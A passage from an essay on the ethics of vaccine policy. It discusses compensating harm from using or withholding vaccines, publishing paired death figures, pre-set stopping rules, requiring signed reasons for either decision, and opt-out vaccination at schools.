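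It also matters why the second child went without the vaccine. If officials carelessly left usable doses in a warehouse, they failed in a duty to protect the child and may owe compensation. If the vaccine had not yet been invented, it is harder to say who would owe anything. If the parents refused a free dose, the child still needs care, but the ministry can reasonably reject the complaint that it did nothing, because it offered the vaccine.

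A reasonable compromise is to pay for care according to need, whatever caused the illness, and to investigate and make a further payment when an intervention caused the harm. General taxes should fund the care, since a tax on vaccines would make vaccinated people pay for the effects of other people's refusals. Even broad schemes often cover less than this. New Zealand's no-fault scheme pays for accidents and injuries from medical treatment but generally not for ordinary illness.

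### Publishing deaths from use and from delay

Compensation comes after the harm, while other measures try to make officials consider both kinds of death when they decide. One is to publish the deaths expected from delaying an intervention beside the deaths expected from using it, covering the same time period and treating uncertainty the same way.

The Winton Centre's 2021 charts of the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits and risks came close to this. They show that officials can get figures for both in time to use them, but not what Britain would have decided without those figures.

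*Nudging Immunity* (Giubilini, Caviola and colleagues, 2019) cites research which found that arguments about risks and benefits rarely convinced hesitant parents, and that strong denials of side effects made vaccines seem more dangerous. But a minister who has to defend a decision in public may respond to paired figures differently from a parent reading a leaflet, and those studies did not test this.

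A paired report should give both the number of deaths caused and the number of lives saved, not only the difference. If a vaccine saved ten children and killed five, reporting only the net five lives saved, or only the five deaths, would leave out part of its effect. The number saved usually comes from a model, so officials could choose assumptions that favour their policy. An independent body could reduce that risk by setting the method before anyone knows the results.

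### Deciding in advance when to stop

Medical trials often have an independent committee that checks the results at planned times and recommends stopping if harm passes a limit set beforehand. Officials could appoint a similar committee and set a limit before a vaccination programme begins, so that they do not have to choose one while a child's death is in the news.

Suppose officials think a new vaccine kills 1 in 10,000 children and the disease kills 10 in 10,000. They agree to pause vaccination if the vaccine kills five or more of the first 10,000 recipients. If their estimate is right, the chance of an unnecessary pause is about 0.4%. If the vaccine is actually as deadly as the disease, the chance of a pause is 97%. These figures assume that investigators can tell which deaths the vaccine caused.

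If the rule for pausing vaccination counted only vaccine deaths, the programme would have the same asymmetry, so officials also need a limit on the pause. They could work out beforehand how many deaths from the disease would be worth accepting to get better data, as in the earlier example of an uncertain vaccine, and commit to ending the pause before those deaths exceeded that number.

The limits have to change with infection rates and the supply of other vaccines, so a fixed limit on clots would have been a poor rule for the AstraZeneca vaccine. Trials provide good evidence that rules set in advance can control false alarms, but much less evidence about whether the public would forgive officials for deaths within the limit.

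### Making both options a choice

A ministry usually has to write a proposal and sign an order to vaccinate, but it can often decline by not acting on the proposal. It could instead require a signature and written reasons for either decision.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In Baron and Ritov's 1992 experiments, people stopped favouring the status quo when both keeping it and changing it required action. When only keeping it required action, they favoured giving it up. Maurice Schweitzer still found some preference for the status quo when inaction was not an option. Requiring a choice may therefore make doing nothing less appealing without eliminating the preference for the status quo.

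These decisions were hypothetical, and ministers face political pressures that an experiment leaves out. But a signature would at least make somebody answerable for a refusal, which is reason enough to require one.

### Vaccination by default

Stronger evidence supports changing what happens when people do nothing. In a 2010 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and colleagues, described by Giubilini and colleagues, a university emailed its employees about free flu vaccinations. Of those given an appointment they could cancel, 45% were vaccinated, compared with 33% of those given a link to make one.

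Giubilini and colleagues propose going further by vaccinating children at school or day care unless their parents opt out. They expect this to work mainly for parents who face practical obstacles or have only weak doubts, and they argue that it restricts freedom less than fines or bans from school. They also report a survey suggesting the British public would support it.

The flu experiment is only indirect evidence for that proposal. Employees with a default appointment still had to turn up and accept the injection, whereas under a school default, a child could be vaccinated because a parent had missed a letter. Defaults can also raise uptake of a vaccine that is a bad choice for some recipients. If schools had given Dengvaxia by default without blood tests, they would have injected children it put at greater risk. Officials should use a default only when the recipient can expect to benefit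 from the vaccine, and they should make exemptions and any useful test easy to get.

### Would people still object after thinking it over?

A more basic objection is that such measures may lead people to ignore a moral distinction they would keep on reflection. Giubilini and colleagues themselves accept that omission bias is not necessarily irrational and might survive careful thought. Baron and Ritov call it a bias because it prevents people from achieving the outcomes they want, and say it persists even when people are aware of it. But someone who believes that causing a death is worse than allowing one does not care only about outcomes.

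Paired figures and compulsory signatures largely avoid this objection. A parent or minister who sees that a vaccine would prevent ten deaths and cause five can still refuse it because they apply a harm weight of 3. The figures show how many deaths are expected to result from refusing, and someone who holds this view on reflection should be able to accept it knowing that number.

Defaults are harder to defend because they work partly through inertia. Supporters can reply that some default is unavoidable, since requiring parents to opt in also influences what they do. But if people have a special say over their own bodies, as Quinn argued, a failure to respond is a better reason to leave someone alone than to inject them. A default appointment still gives people that say, because they can refuse when the nurse asks. For vaccination at school, officials could get much of the same benefit by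 booking every child a place and then following up with each parent for a yes or no.
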